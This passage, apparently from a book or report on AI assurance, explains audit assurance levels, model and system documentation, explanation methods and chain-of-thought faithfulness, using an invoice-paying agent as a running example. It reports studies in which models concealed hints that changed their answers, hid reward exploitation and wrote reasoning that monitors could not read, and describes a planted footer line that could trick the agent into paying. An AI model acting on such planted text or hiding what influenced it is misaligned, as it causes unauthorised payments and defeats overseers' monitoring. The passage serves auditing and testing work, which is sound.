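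Limited assurance covers a wide range. In the Malaysian Institute of Accountants' text, it must at least be likely to raise readers' confidence to a "clearly more than inconsequential" degree, and at most it falls just short of reasonable assurance. The report therefore has to summarise what the auditor did, because readers would otherwise know little about how much the conclusion is worth. The standard also treats the level of assurance as a matter of professional judgement that auditors can't ordinarily quantify, whereas some engineers attach a figure of 95 per cent. Even reasonable assurance is less than certainty, partly because auditors test selectively.

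Two of the standard's rules are useful well outside accountancy. The first is that criteria too vague for reasonable assurance are also too vague for limited assurance, so the finance director can't make up for a vague claim by asking for a less demanding check. The second is that she can't switch to limited assurance partway through because the evidence for reasonable assurance turns out to be missing. But she can ask from the start for different levels of assurance on different subclaims. Reasonable assurance that the bank enforces the limit may take little work, while reasonable assurance that the company owed all the money could mean tracing hundreds of deliveries.

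The IAASB has kept the two levels in ISSA 5000, its newer standard for sustainability reports. *IAASB Releases ISSA 5000 Extracts for Sustainability Assurance* (acts.co.za, 2025) describes separate extracts for limited and reasonable assurance engagements.

### The AI Assurance Levels

In January 2026 the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) proposed a scale made for AI. *Frontier AI Auditing* sets out four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of companies that develop the most capable general-purpose models. AVERI has a stake in the idea because it exists to promote such audits, though its founder, Brundage, writes in *The Launch of AVERI* that it is an action-oriented think tank and does not mainly aim to be an auditor itself.

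| Level | Time and access | What the audit should detect | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; tests of the system from outside, some internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps in the paperwork | Differences between paperwork and practice; anything the company conceals |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; partial access to the system's internals, logs, decision records, interviews across departments | Negligence; favourable test results that the company has cherry-picked | Problems in areas the auditor didn't sample; sustained concealment |
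| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to models, continuous monitoring, a right to examine any decision | Most concealment; large training runs the company hasn't disclosed | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself, or collusion |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident records, hardware checks, separate audit teams, unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new ways of evading checks |

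The levels differ mainly in what the auditor takes on trust. At AAL-1, the auditor trusts most of what the company says. Brundage and colleagues' example of a conclusion at this level is that a three-week evaluation "found no evidence" that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. They concede that such work would not count as an audit under some other industries' standards.

An AAL-2 auditor relies mainly on direct evidence, for instance by repeating some of the company's own tests and checking that the model being audited is the one customers use. The auditor still assumes that the sampled areas are typical and that nobody is actively lying. At AAL-3 the remaining assumptions are that the monitoring works and that at least one auditor is honest and competent. Brundage and colleagues think a very skeptical party still wouldn't rely on an AAL-3 audit when the stakes were very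 high. They intend AAL-4 for such cases, for example checking that the United States and China are both keeping to an agreement on AI safety.

They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026 they considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible. They estimate, with high uncertainty, that AAL-1 would cost 300,000 to 600,000 dollars, AAL-2 a million or more, and the higher levels several million a year. The "should detect" column also lists informed expectations, not detection rates from past audits at each level.

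The scale is awkward to borrow because the auditor's confidence and the scope of the audit rise together, from one system at AAL-1 to the whole company at AAL-3. That suits a regulator who worries about what a developer is doing out of sight. The finance director needs high confidence in a few narrow claims about one system, and the scale has no obvious place for that. ISAE 3000 fits her better because it lets her fix the claim first and then choose the level of assurance. An AAL-1 report on the developer of her model would be worth reading, but it would not show whether her agent makes duplicate payments.

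### Where claims go wrong

Her supplier might well claim in its brochure that the model reads invoices with 99.9 per cent accuracy. Even if that is true, the double payments would continue, because they arise from what the agent can't see, not from how well it reads. A claim about the model therefore doesn't address this risk, which lies in the system. Bloomfield and Rushby note that the American aviation regulator certifies only aircraft, engines and propellers. It certifies software only as part of a specific function in a specific aircraft.

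Brundage and colleagues call this kind of mistake an abstraction error, which means examining one part and drawing a conclusion about the whole. The part can also be an entire system. If a warehouse runs a second copy of the agent with a limit of 50,000 euros, even a flawless report on the first copy will mislead anyone who takes it as a report on the company. In another case, the auditor may examine the payments thoroughly, but any of 30 people in the IT department can edit the list of approved accounts.

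The brochure's figure also does not establish the second subclaim. An accuracy of 99.9 per cent means one error per 1,000 invoices. If each misreading led to an unauthorised payment, there would be one such payment a day, ten times what the subclaim allows. Phrases such as "highly accurate", "regular monitoring" and "robust oversight" are worse, because they set no threshold and so fit any result. Someone who chooses the threshold after seeing the results will usually choose one that the system meets.

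"We have found no evidence of harm" is easily mistaken for "there is no harm". How strongly the first statement supports the second depends on detection power, the probability that an inspection finds a fault that is really there. Suppose an auditor picks 100 of a month's 20,000 payments at random and would recognise any repeat among them. If the month contains 40 repeats, he has about an 82 per cent chance of finding none. If he instead compares each payment only with its order, as the agent does, his detection power is zero, even if he examines all 20,000.

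Bloomfield and Rushby recommend asking how much a piece of evidence adds to what people already believed, and whether it would also support the opposite claim. A clean sample is certain if the agent never pays twice and 82 per cent likely if it pays twice at the present rate. Someone who thought these two possibilities equally likely should therefore raise the chance that the agent never pays twice only from 50 to about 55 per cent after seeing a clean sample. A short program that searches all 20,000 payments for invoices billing the same delivery twice would give much stronger evidence, provided the delivery records are right. If it found nothing, the finance director could fairly tell the visitor that there was no evidence of double payment and expect the statement to be persuasive.

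## What documentation can show

The finance director did not build the model inside her agent, so she knows about it mostly from documents that other people wrote. Her visitor will learn about the agent mainly from documents that she wrote. A document is good evidence that its author made a statement, but whether it is evidence that the statement is true depends on the records that support it, such as a test log or a signed decision that somebody else can look up.

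### From datasheets to system cards

*Datasheets for Datasets* (2018) proposed that people who create a dataset should write a datasheet recording why and how they collected the data, what it contains, how they cleaned it and what it is suitable for. A datasheet for the company's test invoices could show whether somebody deleted duplicates, as people often do when cleaning data. If they did, the tests could never have caught a double payment. But the datasheet can't show how the agent behaves, and *Datasheets for Datasets* warns that datasheets do not completely solve the problems of bias and harm.

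A model card describes a trained model. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018) introduced the format because people who wanted to use a model could not find out beforehand how it might systematically go wrong. According to *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022), the proposed card has nine sections, including performance metrics, training data, evaluation data and ethical considerations. The finance director may find her supplier's card most useful for showing what the supplier did not test. If the supplier evaluated the model only on English text, the card contains no evidence about Polish invoices. It also contains no evidence about the double payments, because they come from the system around the model.

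Developers of the most capable models now publish system cards, which usually describe the model, the safeguards around it and the reasons for releasing it. In *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, Samadi (2026) compared eight release documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta to see whether an outsider could follow the developer's reasoning from test results to the decision to release.

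Anthropic's card for its Claude 4 models does fairly well by this standard. Anthropic had not established that Claude Opus 4 crossed the company's threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, but it could not rule this out, so it released the model with the stronger protections that the threshold calls for. Readers have enough information to dispute that decision because the card gives both the rule and the limits of the evidence. OpenAI's card for GPT-4o is easier to misread because it condenses many tests into an overall risk rating of "medium", and readers may remember the rating but forget how OpenAI arrived at it. According to OpenAI's card for o1, the company tested a near-final version and the one in production may perform differently, which matters to anyone who buys a model. Samadi's comparison is informed criticism based on one author's close reading of a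 few documents, so it doesn't measure the industry.

### What the law requires

Four sets of rules now require developers to write documents of this kind, or will soon.

| Document | Who writes it | Who sees it | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation under the EU AI Act (Article 11 and Annex IV) | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Authorities and official assessors | 2 December 2027 for listed uses, such as credit scoring; 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers |
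| Model report under the EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Companies that sign the code and whose models pose systemic risks | The EU's AI Office; the public may see a summary | 2 August 2025, when the underlying legal duties began |
| Framework and transparency reports under California's SB 53 | Large developers of frontier models | The public; regulators also receive confidential reports | 1 January 2026 |
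| Framework and reports under New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | The public and regulators | 1 January 2027 |

The two dates for high-risk systems are later than those in the original Act. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports the postponement, which took effect in July 2026. Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives the New York date.

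The EU technical file is the most demanding of these documents. Annex IV requires it to cover the system's purpose and version, its design, its data, its risk management and the arrangements for human oversight. It must also include test logs, and test reports dated and signed by the people responsible. The provider must prepare the file before putting the system on the market and must keep the file up to date. An authority can therefore learn from it who tested what and when, but would have to repeat a test to know whether the result was right. The duty to prepare a file probably does not apply to the payments agent, because paying suppliers is not among the Act's listed high-risk uses, but it would apply to the system that assessed Alice's loan application.

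In a model report, the developer describes its tests and safeguards and explains why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. Under the code, the developer should also identify the conditions in which that explanation would no longer hold, which gives the AI Office something definite to watch for. The finance director did something similar when she wrote down what would make her withdraw her claim.

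In a framework, a developer sets out how it will test its models for catastrophic risks, which results would count as dangerous, and what it will do if it gets them. SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a framework, along with a transparency report for each new frontier model. It also forbids them to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. According to *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026), SB 53 and the RAISE Act also require confidential quarterly reports on catastrophic risks from developers' internal use of their own models.

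A framework can prove that a developer made a promise, but to learn whether the developer kept it, a reader needs the later reports and, ideally, someone who can check them. The promises also vary widely. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored developers' commitments on the transparency of their evaluation results, and the scores ranged from 0 to 77 per cent. Anthropic scored highest, OpenAI and Microsoft each scored 64 per cent, and Google DeepMind scored 43 per cent.

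Developers also rewrite their promises. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected every public version he could retrieve of 12 developers' frameworks and traced how individual commitments changed. He then checked whether the developer's own account of a revision would tell a reader about each change. Eight revisions came with an account. He counted 392 material changes in them, and the accounts failed to identify 64 per cent. The figure drops to 30 per cent if mentioning the general type of commitment is enough. Across all 12 revisions, three-quarters of the material changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. Google DeepMind, for instance, had defined one danger threshold partly by an example, a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace of AI research. The new version referred only to "historical rates", and the announcement described the thresholds as "sharpened".

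These percentages need some caution because Zhu both designed the coding rules and settled the disputed cases, language models did the rest of the coding, and no second person coded independently. The coders agreed least about whether an account had fully announced a change or only hinted at it, which is the distinction between the 64 per cent and the 30 per cent. The wording of the DeepMind threshold, however, does not depend on the coding.

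The law currently does little about this. California requires developers to justify material changes to their frameworks, and the EU code requires a changelog explaining how and why a framework changed. Zhu observes that a developer can satisfy either rule with a general description, so he proposes requiring developers to list each changed commitment and the direction of the change. He also found nine files that developers had replaced with different text without updating the version label. The finance director should therefore keep a dated copy of any supplier document she relies on, because a link may lead to different text by the time she needs it.

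### How much the documents leave out

The largest study of model cards is now mainly of historical interest. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) examined Hugging Face as it stood on 1 October 2022, when it hosted 74,970 models. Of these, 32,111 had a card, and they accounted for about 90 per cent of all downloads. A keyword search found a section on training in 74.3 per cent of the cards, one on limitations in 17.4 per cent, and one on evaluation in 15.4 per cent. The figures were higher for the 100 most downloaded models, at 39 per cent for limitations and 47 per cent for evaluation. If anything, these figures overstate how well the models were documented, because a keyword search finds headings but doesn't assess the text below them.

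*AI Transparency Atlas* (2025), a smaller and more recent review, found a similar imbalance in 100 model cards. Technical categories were present more than 90 per cent of the time, while safety-critical categories were often present less than half the time. Developers seem readier to describe how they built a model than where it fails, which is what a buyer mostly needs to know.

The companies behind the best-known models also leave out a lot. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies out of 100 for what they disclose. The average was 40.69, down from 58 the year before. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. The index used new indicators in 2025 and added companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek, so changes in company behaviour don't explain the whole fall. They do explain some of it. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed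 its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025. The index rewards disclosure whatever the information reveals, so IBM's score is not evidence that its models are under control.

A reader who sees a single test result in a document has little reason to assume that a second tester would get the same one, although buyers tend to treat test results as solid evidence. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) compiled about 102,000 reported results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. For 96.5 per cent of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, the records lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. The records came from existing databases, so a few of these settings may appear in original reports that were not copied in full. For 98.2 per cent of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result.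 Where several organisations had reported on the same metric, their results differed by more than the paper's 5 per cent threshold in about half the cases.

The most recent comparison of system cards covers disclosures by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind up to mid-October 2026. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) examines what these developers report about monitoring chain of thought, the working that a model writes out before it answers, which overseers can read for signs of misbehaviour. It lists five things a developer should report about how well such monitoring works, including how often harmful behaviour escapes the monitor. None of the three developers reported all five, but each of the five had been reported by at least one of them. This makes cost and commercial secrecy, which some developers cite to defend gaps, harder to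 accept as general excuses.

The same comparison includes a case in which disclosure drew outside scrutiny but changed less than one might hope. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra even though it reported that the model's chain of thought was substantially harder to monitor than that of its earlier models. Critics noticed the disclosure, and a US senator wrote to the company's chief executive. Davies and Bearman conclude that pressure on a company's reputation may not be enough to preserve this kind of monitoring.

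### Whether documents help readers find faults

Counting the sections in documents shows what writers do, but finding out whether a document helps readers notice problems is much harder, and few researchers have tried. *Understanding Machine Learning Practitioners’ Data Documentation Perceptions, Needs, Challenges, and Desiderata*, based on interviews with 14 practitioners at one technology company, notes that little research has examined whether data documentation meets its users' needs.

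Karen Boyd's doctoral dissertation, *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics* (2020), comes closest to a direct test. Boyd gave 23 engineers an assignment in which a jewellery chain wanted to recognise repeat thieves by their faces. They received 171 photographs, which she had chosen so that most showed white men. She randomly assigned 11 of the engineers to receive a datasheet as well, and asked everyone to think aloud while they worked. Seven of the 11 with a datasheet raised an ethical problem while working, compared with four of the 12 without one. Boyd then interviewed them, and by the time she asked directly about ethical or legal issues, the gap had narrowed to eight of the 11 against seven of the 12.

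The datasheet may have helped engineers notice problems sooner, but the evidence is weak. If it made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap in its favour at least as large as the one in the think-aloud session about 15 times in 100. The datasheet's content is a bigger limitation, because it already acknowledged that the photographs showed mostly white men and that the people in them had not necessarily agreed to their publication. Four engineers raised their first ethical problem while reading the datasheet, and each raised one of these two. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a datasheet helps anyone find a fault its author has missed, and the double payments are that kind of fault.

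*AI Disclosure with DAISY* (2026) cites evaluations in which people found information faster and performed tasks better with cards than with narrative documents. That is a good reason to prefer cards, but looking up a fact is easier than noticing that one is missing. Liang and colleagues wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, spending about 40 minutes on each, and saw a moderate rise in downloads relative to 92 similar models. Better cards may therefore make a model more popular, but nobody checked whether the people who downloaded it chose well.

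### Four questions for a single document

A visitor with one sentence in front of him can do better than count headings. He can ask:

1. Can I trace this claim to a dated record?
2. Could somebody else reproduce the record?
3. Who is in a position to contradict it?
4. Did its author write it, or at least fix the pass mark, before knowing the outcome?

The first three questions resemble existing rules for aircraft software, which Zietsman (2026) summarises in *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness*. Under these rules, evidence must support the particular objective it is cited for, pass review by someone other than its producer, and agree with related records. Zietsman uses the rules to promote his own framework for AI documents, but the distinction he takes from aviation, between evidence that exists and evidence that is sufficient, is useful without that framework. The fourth question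 guards against a pass mark chosen to fit the result.

Suppose the finance director's file contains this sentence:

> We have tested the payments agent thoroughly, and it matches invoices to orders with very high accuracy.

It could instead contain this one:

> On 2 March we agreed to reject version 3.2 if even one payment in the test did not match its order. On 12 March Marta Weiss of internal audit ran the version on 2,000 invoices, which she picked at random from January's 20,000, and compared each payment with its order. All of them matched (test log 31).

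Both sentences may describe the same test. The first includes no threshold and nothing the visitor can look up or repeat, so nobody can contradict it. He also can't tell from it whether anyone defined success before the test.

The second sentence lets him ask for log 31. Another tester could run the same version on the same invoices. A language model may answer differently the second time, so the log should also record the settings. Weiss, who doesn't work for the team that built the agent, could contradict the sentence, and so could records held by the suppliers and the bank. The fourth question is the hardest to settle, because someone could write the date "2 March" in April. It would help if the finance director had e-mailed the pass mark to someone outside her department on the day she set it.

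The second sentence does well on all four questions, but it doesn't show that the company owed the money. The visitor can now see why. Weiss compared each payment only with its order, which misses double payments. Someone who knows how supplier fraud works could spot this in a minute, but nobody could spot it from the first sentence. Brochures presumably contain few sentences this precise because precision makes a claim easier to criticise.

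### The charge of box-ticking

Many engineers think documentation is a form they fill in because a rule requires it, and that nobody reads it and it doesn't change the system. Safety engineers have the same complaint about safety cases that turned into paperwork. There is evidence for this view. Liang and colleagues found that 542 of the 639 environmental impact sections in the model cards they studied appeared to come from the tools that built the models. Even a conscientious author can complete every section without learning anything new. *Interactive Model Cards* (2022), which studied how people use such cards, concludes that documentation can prompt ethical thinking but never replace it.

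The complaint is fair at the time a record is written, but a record that people make during development also lets someone check the work later, when there is a reason to. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* argues that published frameworks and reports leave a written trail that regulators can use if a developer's safety claims turn out to be incomplete, inaccurate or misleading. This is a prediction, and the paper gives no example of it happening.

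In his study, Zhu could count the weakened commitments because the old texts still existed, some on the developers' own websites and some only in the Internet Archive. But Anthropic had withdrawn three earlier versions of another document, its compliance framework, so Zhu could not check the changelog's description of the changes against the texts. The reply to the box-ticking charge therefore works only for records that somebody has kept and other people can obtain.

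Perhaps nobody reads log 31 in March. In July, when the double payments come to light, an auditor wants to know whether they had already begun in January. If two invoices in every thousand were repeats then as well, Weiss's sample of 2,000 would be expected to contain about four, and the chance that it contained none is below 2 per cent. The auditor can take her list of invoices and check the bank's records to see whether the company had already paid for each order, which would take an afternoon. If Weiss had filed only the words "all matched", the auditor would not know which invoices to check.

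## What explanations of a system's decisions can show

The finance director's file describes her agent in general, but her visitor may point to a single payment and ask why the agent made it. She could run a separate program that calculates which parts of the input mattered most, or read out the reasons the language model wrote. Either explanation will probably sound sensible, but it is good evidence about the payment only if it accurately reflects how the agent reached its decision, or if somebody can check the payment without relying on the explanation.

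### Dividing a score between its causes

Engineers call the calculation feature attribution. A feature is one item of the input, such as an applicant's income. The best-known tool, SHAP, uses a rule that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in the 1950s for dividing the proceeds of joint work.

Suppose the bank that refused Alice's loan uses a model that gives each applicant a risk score, and the bank refuses anyone who scores above 35. To keep the sums short, the model considers only her debts and how long she has been in her job. The bank runs it four times, swapping Alice's details for those of a typical applicant:

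| Debts | Time in job | Risk score |
|---|---|---|
| Typical | Typical | 10 |
| Alice's | Typical | 30 |
| Typical | Alice's | 20 |
| Alice's | Alice's | 80 |

Alice scores 70 points more than the typical applicant. To divide these points between her debts and her time in the job, the Shapley rule adds the features one at a time, in every possible order, and averages what each one contributes. If her debts come first, they raise the score from 10 to 30, which is 20 points. If they come second, they raise it from 20 to 80, which is 60 points, so their share is 40. Her time in the job adds 10 points if it comes first and 50 if it comes second, so its share is 30. The two shares add up to the full 70 points.

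The sums are right, but they could easily mislead Alice. The table shows that if she paid her debts down to a typical level, she would score 20 and get the loan. She might instead subtract 40 from 80 and conclude that she would still be over the limit. The subtraction gives the wrong answer because more than half of the 70 points come from the combination of high debts and a new job, and the rule splits those points equally between the two.

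The bank can also get different shares, all correctly calculated, depending on which applicants it compares Alice with. If it compares her with applicants who have debts like hers, the starting score is 30, so her debts contribute nothing and her new job accounts for all 50 remaining points. If it compares her with people who have also just changed jobs, her debts account for all 60 points and the job for none.

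Real models have more features, and each added feature doubles the number of combinations, so 20 features need more than a million runs. An agent that reads hundreds of words per invoice has far more than 20. *Every Explanation Is a Simplification*, a post on an AI assurance blog, explains that for most models, SHAP and a related tool called LIME take the usual shortcut. They vary the input, record how the output changes, and fit a simpler model to the results. The chart of "important features" describes that simpler model. If the sampling misses a combination like Alice's, the chart will be wrong, and its appearance won't reveal the error.

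A follow-up post, *The Explainability Trilemma*, reports a proof by Shrisha Rao that any explanation simpler than the model must disagree with it on some inputs. Those inputs may lie outside the operating domain, so the explanation could still match the model on every input within it. The bank could check how often the two agree on last year's applications, but it would have to check again when a different group of people started applying.

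### Maps that ignore the model

Saliency maps do a similar job for images by highlighting the pixels that seem to matter. The simplest method calculates the gradient, which is how much the model's score would change relative to a tiny change in each pixel. If the score were three times one input plus twice another, the gradient would be 3 for the first and 2 for the second. On a scanned invoice, a bright patch over the total would suggest that the model uses the total.

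Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether such maps depend on the model. They replaced the learned weights of trained image classifiers with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, until no learned weights remained. Plain gradient maps and those from a method called GradCAM changed, but maps from two other methods, Guided Backprop and Guided GradCAM, stayed the same throughout. These unchanged maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, which traces outlines without using a model. A person who sees a bird's outline highlighted may assume that the classifier recognised the bird, when the map only shows that the photograph contains a bird-shaped outline.

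In a further test, Adebayo and colleagues trained classifiers on images with shuffled labels, which the classifiers could only memorise. Guided Backprop still highlighted most of each handwritten digit. An explanation that stays the same when the model has learned nothing true cannot be used to detect what is wrong with the model.

These results are now dated. They concern image classifiers, and *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the outcome depends on the images. When each image contained several objects and only one determined the label, Guided Backprop passed. Failing the test therefore doesn't make a method unsuitable for every use. The test remains more useful than the original results, because anyone who relies on an explanation tool can deliberately break a copy of the model and see whether the explanations change.

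### Disagreement and self-interest

Different tools may explain the same decision differently. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) compared six popular explanation methods on four datasets and found that the methods often disagreed. Data scientists tended to settle such disagreements with improvised rules of thumb. Tools can disagree even if they contain no errors, as Alice's two comparisons show.

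*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) argues that most people who demand an explanation are in some conflict with whoever provides it. No method gives the single right explanation, so the provider can choose the method, settings and comparison that suit its interests. For example, a bank that doesn't want to discuss how it treats people with new jobs can compare Alice with others who have just changed jobs. The explanation would then leave out her new job, even though the bank's calculation was correct.

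Bordt and colleagues conclude that explanations computed after the fact can't deliver the transparency that the law is meant to ensure. That seems right when the bank hands over a finished chart. The objection is weaker if a regulator fixes the method and the comparison before anyone applies for a loan, and weaker still if Alice can have the model run again with one detail changed.

### Whether explanations help people catch errors

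Even a perfectly faithful explanation may not help the person who reads it. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) tested this in experiments with 3,800 participants, who estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model. Some saw the model's whole formula, while others saw only its inputs and estimate.

The formula that some people saw was the model itself, so no explanation could have been more faithful. People who saw a formula with few features were better at predicting the model's estimates, but the researchers did not find that they followed those estimates more closely. People who could see the formula were also worse at noticing and correcting the model's large mistakes, apparently because they had too much to take in.

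The participants were not professional valuers. An accountant with an afternoon for the task might do better, but the employee who has less than 29 seconds to approve each payment probably would not. If the finance director adds an explanation to every payment, she should plant some incorrect payments and count how many the employee catches with and without the explanations.

### Planting a cue

A language model can give reasons both in its chain of thought, before it answers, and in the answer itself. The company in Turin, whose agent attaches a paragraph of reasons to every payment, could test these paragraphs by planting a cue. It would take 200 invoices that the agent has refused because they don't match an order, add a line to each footer claiming that the head of accounts has already approved the payment, and run them again. If the agent then paid 30 of them, and 21 of the 30 paragraphs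 mentioned the footer, it would have reported using the cue in 70 per cent of cases. The other nine paragraphs might cite the supplier's long record instead.

Researchers have used this kind of test on language models since Turpin and colleagues proposed it in 2023. The best-known results are from 2025, when Anthropic researchers gave models multiple-choice questions containing a hint at the answer and counted how often the chain of thought acknowledged a hint that had changed the answer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25 per cent of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 per cent. Models trained to exploit the hints for reward acknowledged doing so less than 2 per cent of the time.

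Both models are now old, and later results vary widely. Young gave 12 open-weight reasoning models 498 questions with six types of hint, and kept the 10,276 cases in which a model switched to the wrong answer that a written hint suggested. The models acknowledged the hint in 69.7 per cent of these cases. Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent, and a model's size made little difference to its rate.

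Models acknowledged 79.4 per cent of the hints that claimed to come from unauthorised access to the answers, but only 35.5 per cent of those that claimed the model had given the same answer in an earlier conversation. If the same is true of agents, an agent that pays invoices may often fail to disclose that it was influenced by a claim such as "you agreed to this last month", which a fraudster might write.

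Young also searched the chains of thought and the final answers for telltale words. The hint appeared in about 87.5 per cent of the chains of thought but only 28.6 per cent of the answers. One model, GPT-OSS-120B, mentioned it in 93 per cent of its chains of thought and in none of its answers. Counting words is a rough method, but the gap is large. A company that receives only the final paragraph, as Turin does, reads the less informative text.

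### How much the percentages mean

DeepSeek-R1 scored 39 per cent in Anthropic's 2025 test and 74.8 per cent in Young's 2026 test. The difference does not show that models became more likely to acknowledge hints, because Young's hints were more explicit, his definition of acknowledgement was broader, and the model may have changed in the meantime. In a companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, Young scored the same 10,276 cases in three ways. A search for set phrases gave an acknowledgement rate of 74.4 per cent, the search plus a panel of language models gave 82.6 per cent, and a single, stricter model gave 69.7 per cent. For hints attributed to a professor, the panel method gave 97.3 per cent and the stricter model 53.9 per cent. The chain of thought nearly always mentioned the professor, but the stricter model often found no sign that the answer depended on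 the professor's opinion.

A model might also have given the hinted answer without the cue, as *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) points out. Turin can estimate how often this happened by running the 200 invoices again without the extra line. If the agent still pays four of them, the line probably caused only about 26 of the 30 payments. If those four are among the nine whose paragraphs don't mention the footer, the admission rate rises to 21 out of 26, or 81 per cent.

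In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object that a short text can't list everything that influenced a model, so one that omits the hint may be incomplete without being false. They tested three small models and found that replacing the whole chain of thought with three dots often changed the answer, even in cases that the hint test had marked as unfaithful, so the answer depended partly on the chain of thought. They also generated many chains of thought per question. With one model and the professor hint, the chance that at least one of 16 mentioned the hint was close to 90 per cent. More attempts made little difference when the hints were hidden labels or visual marks.

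This is a good reason not to call every omission a lie, but it is little help to an auditor. A model that mentioned the hint 13 per cent of the time would have an 89 per cent chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 attempts. The auditor usually has one chain of thought for each payment, and if it omits the footer, it doesn't matter to him whether the text is false or merely incomplete.

Explanations can also be unfaithful when no one has planted a hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found that models took illogical shortcuts without mentioning them. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) checks a model's explanations by changing the input and seeing whether the output changes as the explanation implies. It describes models that answer yes both when asked whether X is greater than Y and when asked whether Y is greater than X. It also found chains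 of thought that left out important parts of a decision. None of these studies measures how often an agent that pays invoices gives unfaithful explanations. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) suggests that using a rate from another setting would be unwise, since a cue in a supplier's PDF reaches the model by a different route from a hint in a user's question.

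### When the model writes less down

The 2025 experiments studied models that wrote long chains of thought but left things out. By September 2026, OpenAI's newest model had raised a further worry because it often wrote much less. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests in which a second model, the monitor, tries to infer what Astra did from its chain of thought, from its actions and final output, or from all of these.

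When the monitor saw only the chain of thought, it did worse with Astra than with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at most lengths of reasoning. Astra's chains of thought were shorter and more often empty or nearly empty. The gap mostly closed when Astra wrote at length, but not in every case. In one test, researchers added a patient's opinion to a health question. The opinion shifted Astra's answers, but the reasons in its chain of thought seemed independent of that opinion. Astra could also do more than earlier models without writing out any reasoning.

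When the monitor saw only actions and outputs, it did better with Astra than with Sol. This was partly a real improvement, because Astra's final answers cited the added information more often, but it also partly came from the monitor's mistakes about Sol. Across the tests, monitors that could read the chain of thought did substantially better than those limited to actions, so reading it is still worthwhile.

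OpenAI says Astra is better aligned than Sol, meaning that it more reliably behaves as intended. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) concludes that auditors need techniques beyond reading the chain of thought. A company has little reason to exaggerate a weakness in its own product, so this conclusion deserves more trust than the claim about alignment. Anyone whose case for control rests on reading a model's reasoning should repeat the planted-cue test whenever the supplier changes the model.

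### The uses that survive

The Centre for Assuring Autonomy at the University of York lists four reasons for wanting explanations: to justify a decision, correct errors in training, improve performance, and discover what influences learning. The evidence counts most strongly against using explanations to justify decisions, because the reader has to accept the explanation. For the other three purposes, an engineer can treat the explanation as a suggestion and test it.

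Explanations are therefore useful for finding faults. If one of the agent's explanations in Turin reads "approved by the head of accounts, according to the footer", the employee who reads it has found something alarming, whether or not the rest of the explanation is faithful. She can add the same line to other invoices and see what the agent pays. But if no explanation mentions a footer, she can't conclude that footers have no effect.

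In *Think Before You Lie* (2026), a language model read another model's reasoning, cut off before the decision, and predicted whether the decision would be honest. It was right in 97 per cent of the honest cases but only 53 per cent of the deceptive ones. Half the cases were deceptive, so a prediction of deception would be right about 95 per cent of the time and a prediction of honesty only about 67 per cent. Where deception is rare, most predictions of deception will be wrong, though checking a false alarm may take only a few minutes.

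Explanations also help people contest decisions. If the bank tells Alice that her debts counted against her, she can reply that she repaid one in May, and the bank can correct its records even if the attribution was poor. It helps her more if the bank has to tell her what would have changed the outcome. Somebody can test a claim such as "With typical debts you would have scored 20, and we would have lent to you" by running the model again.

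An agent's reasons are most useful when somebody can check its output without trusting those reasons. Suppose the payments agent writes that an invoice matches order 4471 and delivery note 902, and that the company has not paid for that order before. An employee can check all three claims. If they are correct, the company owes the money, even if the agent paid for some other reason. With the consultant's bill for advice, there may be nothing to look up, so a person still has to judge the bill, however convincing the agent's reasons sound.

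## What inspecting a model's internals can show

An agent's written reasons can leave out what influenced it, so some researchers examine the model's calculations instead. When the payments agent reads an invoice, its model turns each fragment of text into a long list of numbers and revises that list through dozens of layers. Engineers call these numbers activations, and anyone who has the model's weights can record them. The finance director can't, because she rents the model and doesn't have its weights. But her supplier might tell her that its researchers have inspected the model's internals and found no hidden faults, and she would need to know how strong that evidence is.

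### Probes, features and interventions

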